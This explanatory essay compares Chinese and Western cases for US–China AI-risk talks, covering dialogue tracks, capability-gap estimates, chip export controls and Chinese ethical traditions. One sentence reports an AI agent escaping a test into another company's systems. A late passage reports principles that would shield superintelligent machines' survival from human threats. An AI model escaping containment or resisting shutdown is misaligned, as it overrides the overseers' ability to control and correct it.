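# How Chinese and Western arguments for US–China engagement on AI risk differ

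## Who argues for US–China talks on AI risk, and what do they mean by engagement?

US–China engagement on AI risk means sustained talks, exchanges or agreements between the two countries about the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes negotiations between the two governments and private meetings of scientists and scholars. Some of the dangers are familiar, such as criminals using AI to break into computer networks. Writers on the subject also discuss far worse ones, including *catastrophic risk*, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or more, and *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them.

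The two countries are also rivals in AI. Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and Beijing accuses it of pursuing a monopoly, according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). People in both countries still argue for talks, but for different reasons. Chinese advocates stress sovereignty, development, ethical traditions, the role of the state and an equal voice for all countries, while Western advocates stress preventing catastrophe, checking compliance and dealing with whoever leads in AI.

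### What engagement covers

People use "engagement" to mean steps that vary widely in how formal they are. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She asks for exchanges on how to test AI systems for safety, rehearsals for an AI emergency, and discussion of terminology, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which collected Chinese opinion around the May 2026 summit. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a more formal step, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

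Treaties are the most ambitious form of engagement. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at GovAI, a research organisation, describes a proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term. Someone who supports an emergency line may well oppose a pause, so we need to know which kind of engagement a person supports.

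Diplomats classify these contacts by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who cannot make commitments for a state. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have met since 2023. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, with serving officials usually attending in a personal capacity. The line between official and unofficial participants is not always clear on the Chinese side, because many of the universities and think tanks that send participants are state institutions.

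Unofficial meetings, known as Track 2 dialogues, matter partly because official talks are easily broken off. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Track 2 dialogues continued during the long gap in official AI talks after 2024. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West.

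The people in the two tracks expect different things. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had experience negotiating with China, and six participants in Track 2 or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. The sample is very small, and most of the thirteen people were found through one diplomat's contacts. Still, the difference is plausible, because the former officials had watched earlier agreements fail.

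In November 2023, the US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to open talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen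 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Why these two countries

The case for talks between just these two countries rests on how much of frontier AI development is concentrated in them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that US developers built every model at the frontier of its capability index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Their closest competitors are Chinese. China has reached this position with far less private AI investment, $12.4 billion against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University figures reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. A Chinese promise about frontier AI might therefore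 have to bind many more firms than an American one.

Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese models trail. Epoch AI, CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI models) and the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), have each estimated the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports two more estimates, from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence and from Zhang Yaqin, founder of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

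| Estimate | Models or period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
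| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | about 3 per cent in performance |

Most of the figures in months show how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The two middle rows concern the same Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the start-up Moonshot AI, but differ by a factor of about three because they use different measures of ability. scaling01 points out that the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. Epoch AI's index assigns each test a difficulty, which is the level of ability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical fit over many tests then gives each model one ability score, so that good results on easy tests count for less. On FrontierMath, a set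 of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below an American model that was then seven months old.

The gap was wider still in hacking. In joint testing by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test of writing attack code for a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average.

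The most defensible estimate of the lag in broad capability in mid-2026 is therefore about four to six months, with a shorter lag for everyday coding and a longer one for cyberattack. This is consistent with a second Epoch AI estimate, which puts the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Chinese developers made the leading open-weight models that summer. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage has fallen from about 9% in May, which suggests that the gap kept narrowing into the autumn. But that percentage cannot be converted into months, and one new release on either side can change it.

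Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until Kimi K3 appeared, though the broader measures do not support the article's title. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to measuring the gap in months. They argue that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone considering a slowdown needs to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, and a count of months does not measure that.

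### The speakers

In China, the leadership and the ministries set the official position. After the May summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance (quoted in Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). His statement puts development ahead of governance. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has spoken of a "race to the top" on safety.

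State think tanks, a level below the ministries, also make the case for engagement. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign-policy institutes, argued in an essay on the eve of the May summit that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring about effective global governance of AI. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for Track 1 talks to resume. Scholars at university centres supply much of the detail, including Xiao and her colleague Sun Chenghao at Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, makes the case to Western audiences. She urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to the newsletter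 on Chinese expert opinion. Scientists such as Yao add technical authority.

American officials who support talks with China also want the United States to win the AI race. Trump has repeatedly said that "whoever wins AI, wins", while his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants to talk to China about "avoiding shared risks", according to ABC News. Bessent leads on AI for Washington from the Treasury, which helps to explain why the first session took place as part of trade talks. Think-tank scholars make a more developed case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, for example, argues that the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust. AI scientists and safety organisations, including Bengio and the researchers at GovAI, put more weight on what future systems might do.

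Company leaders are harder to classify. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI but also for the United States to keep looking for ways to limit Chinese AI development. China's foreign ministry called the warnings about China "fearmongering".

British and other European voices argue from outside the US–China AI race. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison because it has shown no serious interest in competing. Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 despite domestic objections, and its AI Security Institute shared the work of testing Kimi K3. The European Union has a binding AI law and a stronger attachment to common rules. In Paris in February 2025, France, the EU and China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The American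 position had not softened by the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The EU can therefore be closer to China than to the United States on whether global rules should exist, though it shares few of China's reasons.

Some people on each side distrust engagement. One American camp sees China itself as the main AI safety risk. According to Kimmel, its members argue that Beijing gains from long negotiations that change nothing, and they point to its slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments. Others in the West would welcome a deal but plan for not getting one. For example, tilmanr and Schaeffer write about how US companies could slow down if no agreement with China is possible.

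Chinese distrust is directed at the United States. A state-media article that Kimmel cites accuses Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Even Cai, who favours cooperation, rejects China's "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. Outright opposition to talks that Xi has endorsed rarely appears in the Chinese writing that reaches foreign readers, but its rarity there is only weak evidence that nobody opposes them.

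### How outsiders can know Chinese views

Official readouts, the summaries that a government issues after a meeting, are the best guide to what Beijing will publicly endorse, but a poor guide to its reasons. The Chinese announcement of the May 2026 dialogue did not describe the scope of the talks. Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which is good evidence of what Washington wanted but does not show that Beijing had accepted the same agenda. Two other claims of agreement need the same caution because they also come from American officials. CBS News reported a White House statement that Xi and Trump had agreed to say "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on a television interview that Bessent gave after Shenzhen.

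Party publications, mainly the newspaper *People's Daily* and the theory journal *Qiushi*, are written for officials and party members in China. Just before the May summit, *People's Daily* named AI safety as a challenge shared with the United States, which signaled to Chinese readers that the subject was acceptable. It is much harder to infer from such an article how high the leadership ranks AI safety against growth or chip supplies.

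Essays by scholars vary more, because scholars propose specific measures and disagree about them. They also write under censorship, and many advise the state or hope to. Their views are not government policy, as the newsletter that collected the essays warns, but they help shape the domestic debate. Most foreign readers read these essays in translation, in newsletters that choose pieces showing an interest in AI safety, so they probably overestimate how much Chinese experts write about it. The most informative passages tend to be those that state a condition or a refusal, as Cai's does, since an author who only wanted to please foreigners would have left them out.

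English-language articles in the state press need the most care. Zhu's piece for *China Daily* argues for cooperation by quoting almost entirely people based in the United States. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) opens with a foreign visitor who says that the two countries "absolutely need constructive cooperation", and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a discussion at Brookings. The quotations may be accurate, but the articles show the case that Chinese editors want foreigners to hear and reveal little about what Chinese specialists say to one another. Interviews that Chinese scholars give to foreign news agencies also need some care, though less than these articles. Sun told the Associated Press in September that China is paying growing attention to loss of control. He had already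 listed loss of control over AI agents in May among the risks to assess jointly, so he did not come up with the concern just for that interview.

Western speakers also have audiences in mind. Bessent and Kratsios made several of their statements on American television, and chief executives who warn about Chinese AI are also talking about their competitors. Readers can correct for this more easily than for Chinese statements, because American opponents of talks publish under their own names and criticize the official account in detail.

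## How do sovereignty and development support the Chinese case for talks?

Chinese advocates of talks start from a fact that Western advocates also accept, which is that AI can do harm across borders. They combine it with two principles of Chinese foreign policy: each state governs itself, and each state has a right to develop. In steps, the argument is:

1. The most serious AI risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone.
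2. No state may impose its rules on another.
3. Every state has an equal right to develop and use AI.
4. States should therefore manage the risks through talks between equals, and those talks should leave each side free to develop AI.

Few people dispute that AI risks cross borders. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao gives the examples of AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and disinformation, all of which can spread instability from one country to others. In September 2026 she added the case of an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and was contained with help from an open Chinese model made by Z.ai (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

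The earlier steps of the argument don't establish that talks should leave development free. If no state may impose rules on another, Washington may not dictate terms to Beijing, but the two could still agree as equals to slow down. To reach the conclusion, one must also hold that development matters at least as much as safety. The claim that AI risks cross borders is also in tension with the claim about sovereignty. If a model built in one country can shut down hospitals in another, the second country has a legitimate interest in how the first one builds it. The two claims are compatible only if sovereignty means that a state must consent to any limits on it, and not that it should have none.

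### The argument in official texts

The argument appears in two texts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Action Plan came out of the World AI Conference in July 2025.

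| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | AI suppliers should respect "national sovereignty" and obey local law | "respecting national sovereignty" is a guiding principle |
| Development | All countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" | Support for poorer countries "in line with their national conditions" |
| Access to technology | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
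| Safety | AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Shared information on risks, emergency response, mutual recognition of safety assessments |

The Initiative also calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", which is the premise the argument needs. It gives countries an equal right to develop AI regardless of their "size, strength, or social system", so a one-party state has the same right as a democracy. The text objects to coercive measures and to "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, but it names no country. Readers would still have known that Beijing meant the United States, because it had by then been expanding its controls on advanced chips for a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

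The Initiative's passage on sovereignty concerns companies that sell AI abroad and governments that use AI to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order", a narrower scope than many summaries give it. Beijing was therefore asking for protection from foreign AI as well as from foreign rules about Chinese AI. The Initiative also contains safety commitments, including testing by level of risk and AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not specify who would do the reviewing and monitoring.

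The Action Plan is friendlier in tone. It describes AI as an "international public good" and leaves out the complaints about coercion and exclusive groups, perhaps because China was by then looking for partners to carry out a programme. Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points, and most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. The most useful addition for talks with Washington is mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's safety assessments. The two countries would have to trust each other's testers but would not need to inspect each other.

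### Cai Cuihong's three principles

*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), which *China Daily* published on 14 May 2026 during Trump's visit to Beijing, gives the fullest version of the argument by a scholar. The United States leads in frontier models, advanced chips, cloud platforms and standards bodies, and Cai argues that it is turning that lead into power over the rules. China's strengths are its manufacturing base, its open-source models and its ability to put AI to use cheaply. She argues that each country tries to protect itself by getting ahead, and that the harder both try, the less secure both may become. She proposes guardrails such as risk alerts, incident reports and crisis communication, based on three principles.

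The first is reciprocity, a term both governments use. China's foreign ministry asked in September for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), and Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Cai uses it more precisely to mean that neither side writes the standards while the other submits to inspection. The two countries can compare how they classify risks, report incidents, detect deepfakes and attack their own models to find weaknesses. China can also support common formats for evaluating models. But it cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard, and safety evaluation must not become "a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".

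Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Cai's refusal therefore protects trade secrets as well as sovereignty, and American companies and officials guard such secrets too. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Washington seems very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors audit that model's weights. Any country with a leading AI industry would probably insist on this part of Cai's position.

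Her second principle is bounded scope. Talks can cover cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure, and limits on AI in nuclear command. Cai objects to governments using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for securitizing civilian technology. Securitizing means treating an ordinary economic or scientific matter as a threat to national security, which makes it easier to restrict. Her examples include cloud services, open-source models, academic contacts and the movement of skilled people. Cai warns that if governments do this too freely, there will be less room for cooperation and AI development will split into separate blocs.

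This boundary is hard to draw in practice because some civilian technologies can also be misused. People who download an open-source model can modify it without the developer's knowledge, and the changes may disable its safeguards. Talks on keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals can hardly leave such models out. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a compromise: the two sides would work together to make open models safer, and Washington would not press China to give them up. Cai could accept this, but the compromise would be harder to sustain if an open model became so dangerous that no known safeguard was adequate.

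Openness, the third principle, means that AI governance should not be limited to a few technological powers. Cai wants international bodies such as the United Nations and the BRICS group of emerging economies to have a role. She also wants the leading AI countries to help poorer ones with computing power, data, training and low-cost tools. This makes the right to develop a claim to assistance as well as a complaint about obstruction.

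Cai narrowed her expectations in August, in an interview published as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She said the best subjects for cooperation are risks that cross borders, that no country can handle alone, and that the two sides can discuss without opening up their most sensitive technology. One example is a shared method for testing whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build. She did not expect advanced chips to become a focus of cooperation in the near term. She also criticized American chip policy at length, but did not make changing it a condition for talks about risk.

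### Whether chips belong in talks about risk

Other Chinese advocates connect the two subjects more closely. Chips came up at the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, complains that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who objected to export controls. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and now argues for tighter controls, so this is a partisan account. But a columnist in the state-run Global Times confirmed afterwards that the Chinese side had clearly stated its position on US restrictions, and called it a "fantasy" to suppress China while expecting it to follow the American lead in a dialogue. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI, including the limits of US export controls.

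Some advocates treat chip policy as a test of sincerity. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), by three researchers at Cai's institute, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Outsiders can indeed observe licensing decisions much more easily than intentions. But a government can sincerely fear AI-designed pathogens and also want to stay ahead of its main rival. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes, yet in 1963 they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chip controls are good evidence that Washington regards China as a rival, but they reveal little about whether it takes the risks of AI seriously.

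A more persuasive reason is the fear that safety will become a pretext for containment. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to hold back the country's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Xi objected in July 2026 to "overstretching the national security concept". Some American writing supports this fear. McGuire expects that serious safety agreements would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI". He envisages modest constraints on the United States too, but wants China to negotiate from a position of weakness.

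Xiao makes a more modest case. She thinks the obstacles to cooperation are mainly political, because experts already discuss the technical questions in unofficial meetings. She writes that it would help to avoid new "sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue", but she does not make the removal of existing controls a condition. This request would not require Chinese officials to give up any of their principles or American officials to sell more chips. She also criticizes Beijing for failing to publish a clear agenda, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics.

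The sale of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, gives some evidence of what Beijing wants. Around the time of the May summit, Washington reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The conditions included giving the US government a share of the revenue and routing the chips through the United States for testing. Researchers at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance write that these terms raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. In November, Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne.

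Chinese companies have not bought the H200 chips, which would be odd if Chinese officials brought up export controls only to get more American chips. One explanation is that Beijing objects in principle to the conditions on the sales, which fits the argument from sovereignty. Another is that it wants to protect its own chipmakers, which supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. Bessent favoured the second explanation, but both may be true. Beijing may also be holding out for better chips than the H200.

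Western advocates who want to leave chips to economic channels have different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander see the dialogue as an exchange of technical knowledge, in which each side learns how the other tests and controls its models. Neither side has to give anything up, so there is nothing to trade for chips. They also argue that the United States should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. An American commitment not to do so would address the Chinese fear of containment, if Beijing believed it. But chips can stay out of the talks only while the talks remain modest. Two governments that wanted to limit how fast they build frontier AI would end up negotiating about chips, because computing power is its main input.

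McGuire also wants chips kept off the agenda, but to give the United States leverage. McGuire estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks that much tighter controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four, which would make China fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously. Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. It thinks that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less (Domino Theory, *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

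McGuire's plan would exclude export controls from the negotiations but use them to change what China will accept, so a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that the controls and the talks belong to a single policy. Domino Theory reports that Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, warns that a strategy that publicly describes Chinese progress as illicit will make technical dialogue harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, since they have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

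The evidence on whether the controls work does not settle the dispute. Cai points out that Kimi K3 came close to the frontier despite years of restrictions. But nobody knows how much closer Chinese developers would have come with unrestricted access to chips, and McGuire blames the narrow gap on loopholes. One of the largest loopholes, which Washington moved to close in November, was the rental of American chips in other countries.

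### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule intended to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day that Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen.

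According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs an American licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US export-control measure of computing capacity. An H200 scores just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so operators can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between sites.

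The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Beijing replied on 17 November in the language of the Initiative. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law outside its territory, and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*,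 2026).

The strength of this complaint depends on what a right to develop AI includes. It could mean that nobody may stop a country from developing AI, or that other countries must sell it what it needs. An ordinary ban on selling chips to China breaches only the second version, and the United States can answer that a sovereign country may choose its customers. China has a better case against the rule on remote access, which governs what a Malaysian company may do in Malaysia for a Chinese client. The United States answers that the chips are American technology, and that a sales ban achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips in a nearby country. Both governments claim the right to run their own affairs, so appealing to sovereignty cannot settle the dispute.

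The rule also tested Chinese advocates' claim that talks lose credibility while controls tighten. Its timing was nearly the opposite of what Xiao had asked for, but the Chinese government did not break off contact over it. The meeting went ahead, and Xi received Trump at the airport, which Ng reports Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent then announced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

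That is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but it covers only one week. Both leaders had other reasons to meet, including a trade truce due to expire in January 2027. The agreement Bessent described also didn't require either country to build weaker AI. Tighter controls could still prevent agreements that require larger concessions, and because of the 90-day period, the rule will not fully affect Chinese companies until February.

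The rule also casts doubt on whether Washington can leave chips to a separate economic channel. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chinese negotiators therefore face the Treasury, Bessent's department, on both chips and AI risk, and would find it hard to treat the two subjects as unrelated.

An administration that wanted to hold back new controls before each round of talks could not promise that Congress would do the same. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that proposals in the Senate include letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China. If Beijing waited for a steady American policy on chips before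 discussing AI risk, it might wait for years.

### Whether sovereignty rules out scrutiny

Critics also object that reducing the risks of AI may require outsiders to check what a country's developers are doing, which a government that guards its sovereignty closely will not allow. McGuire points to China's long reluctance to accept arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire concludes that China would probably not keep an agreement that limited its AI, and that nobody could verify one.

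The Chinese reply is that sovereignty rules out imposed limits, but states routinely accept limits they negotiate in treaties. For example, China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit its chemical plants and those of other members. Cai's rejection of compliance frameworks that the United States defines "unilaterally" fits this reply, as does the Initiative's call for norms and standards based on "broad consensus".

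The reply succeeds in principle, but it does not show that Beijing would accept any particular check on its AI developers. Neither official text proposes foreign inspection, and Cai's objection to intrusive audits would seem to apply even to an audit designed by both countries. The November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons is not a precedent either because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, each country had its own reasons for that policy and neither made it depend on what the other did.

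The objection is weaker for open-weight models, which include many of China's leading ones. Foreign governments can test these without asking permission, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. Outsiders can therefore examine China's best public models more closely than Chinese researchers can examine the best American ones. They don't have this access to models that are still in training or that a company keeps to itself. Scrutinizing those would require access to the weights, data and engineering details that Cai wants to protect, and American developers are no more willing to show theirs to China.

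## What do ethical traditions and state-led regulation add to the Chinese case?

The argument from sovereignty explains how Beijing wants other governments to treat it, but gives them little reason to expect goodwill from China or to believe that Chinese companies would follow an agreement. Two further arguments address those doubts. The first is that Chinese philosophy favours coexistence over domination, which makes it a good guide for countries that have to live with powerful AI and with each other. The second is that the Chinese state already supervises its AI companies closely, so it could make them comply.

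### Harmony, nature and change

*AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (Wong, 2021) adopts the philosopher Kam-por Yu's account of Confucian harmony. On this account, harmony means balancing one thing against another, and accepting some things while rejecting others. It requires neither complete agreement nor unprincipled compromise. Wong adds that harmony is a continuing process in which people adjust their relations with one another and with technology so that everyone involved gains. *Datong*, or Grand Union, is the Confucian picture of a good society, where rulers serve the public and people care for more than their own parents and children. AI that served *datong* would aim to benefit the general public and remove the causes of social problems, whereas most "AI for good" projects treat the symptoms.

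In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, writes that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above the rest of nature. Daoists hold that people should follow the natural course of things, the *dao*, and Buddhists regard all sentient beings as equal. Both also treat constant change as normal. Song thinks this helps to explain why there has been "much less panic" in China about AI as a threat to human existence. Daoist teaching already includes many immortals, and she suggests that a digital super-being would be another. She also stresses self-cultivation, arguing that people must improve themselves before they can build moral machines, and wants them to give up a "zero-sum competition mentality".

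The same ideas can support restraint. Song writes that because AI is not a natural development, respect for nature sometimes requires people to suppress it. She edited the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a 2020 Chinese collection in which 17 thinkers discuss AI. It grew out of workshops for AI scientists and philosophers that began in late 2017. Its chapters complicate the simple contrast between a calm East and an anxious West. Zhao Tingyang's warns that unlimited technological progress may be a dangerous gamble, and Li Chenyang's is about AI and "the End of Humanity". According to Song, Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after elderly parents threaten the family duties on which Confucianism rests.

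### From the Beijing Principles to official slogans

Harmony entered Chinese AI policy through the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in May 2019 and Peking and Tsinghua universities endorsed. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. Most of the fifteen principles cover matters that would be familiar in Europe, such as privacy, fairness and transparency. The more distinctive "Harmony and Cooperation" principle recommends cooperation across regions to avoid a "malicious AI race", and a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" for coping with AI's effects.

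A month later, a government expert group issued eight national principles, beginning with "harmony and friendliness" in DigiChina's *Translation*. The group also encouraged international dialogue "with full respect for the principles and practices of AI development in various countries", in the English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). This applies the idea of coexistence to diplomacy. If harmony does not require agreement, a one-party state and a democracy can manage AI risks together without either becoming more like the other.

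President Xi made a similar point at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), asked all countries to take a "people-centered approach" and develop AI "for good", without eroding "the diversity of world civilizations". But respect for diversity can also protect a government from criticism. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

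The slogans "people-centred" and "AI for good" owe less to the philosophical traditions than they seem to. The Communist Party applies "people-centred" to policy of every kind, and the phrase conflicts with traditions that do not put people at the centre. Zeng made a similar contrast in 2019, when he said that many companies were developing human-centric AI but China wanted to promote "harmony between the human and ecology", according to CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019). "AI for good" is not specifically Chinese, since Google, Microsoft and Facebook have all run programmes under similar names, as Wong notes.

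### Zeng Yi on living with superintelligence

Zeng has taken the idea of coexistence further than any official text. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) imagine a society that humans share with machines at least as intelligent as they are. Under one principle, which applies the Confucian golden rule to machines, humans should not do to other forms of life what they would not want done to themselves. Another would forbid humans to threaten the survival of such machines as a group for human benefit, unless the machines posed an extreme risk to human existence.

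Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, propose a way to get there. Alignment usually means making an AI system follow human intentions and values. They argue that this cannot work in one direction only, because a superintelligence would have no reason to keep to conventional human values. Their plan has two parts:

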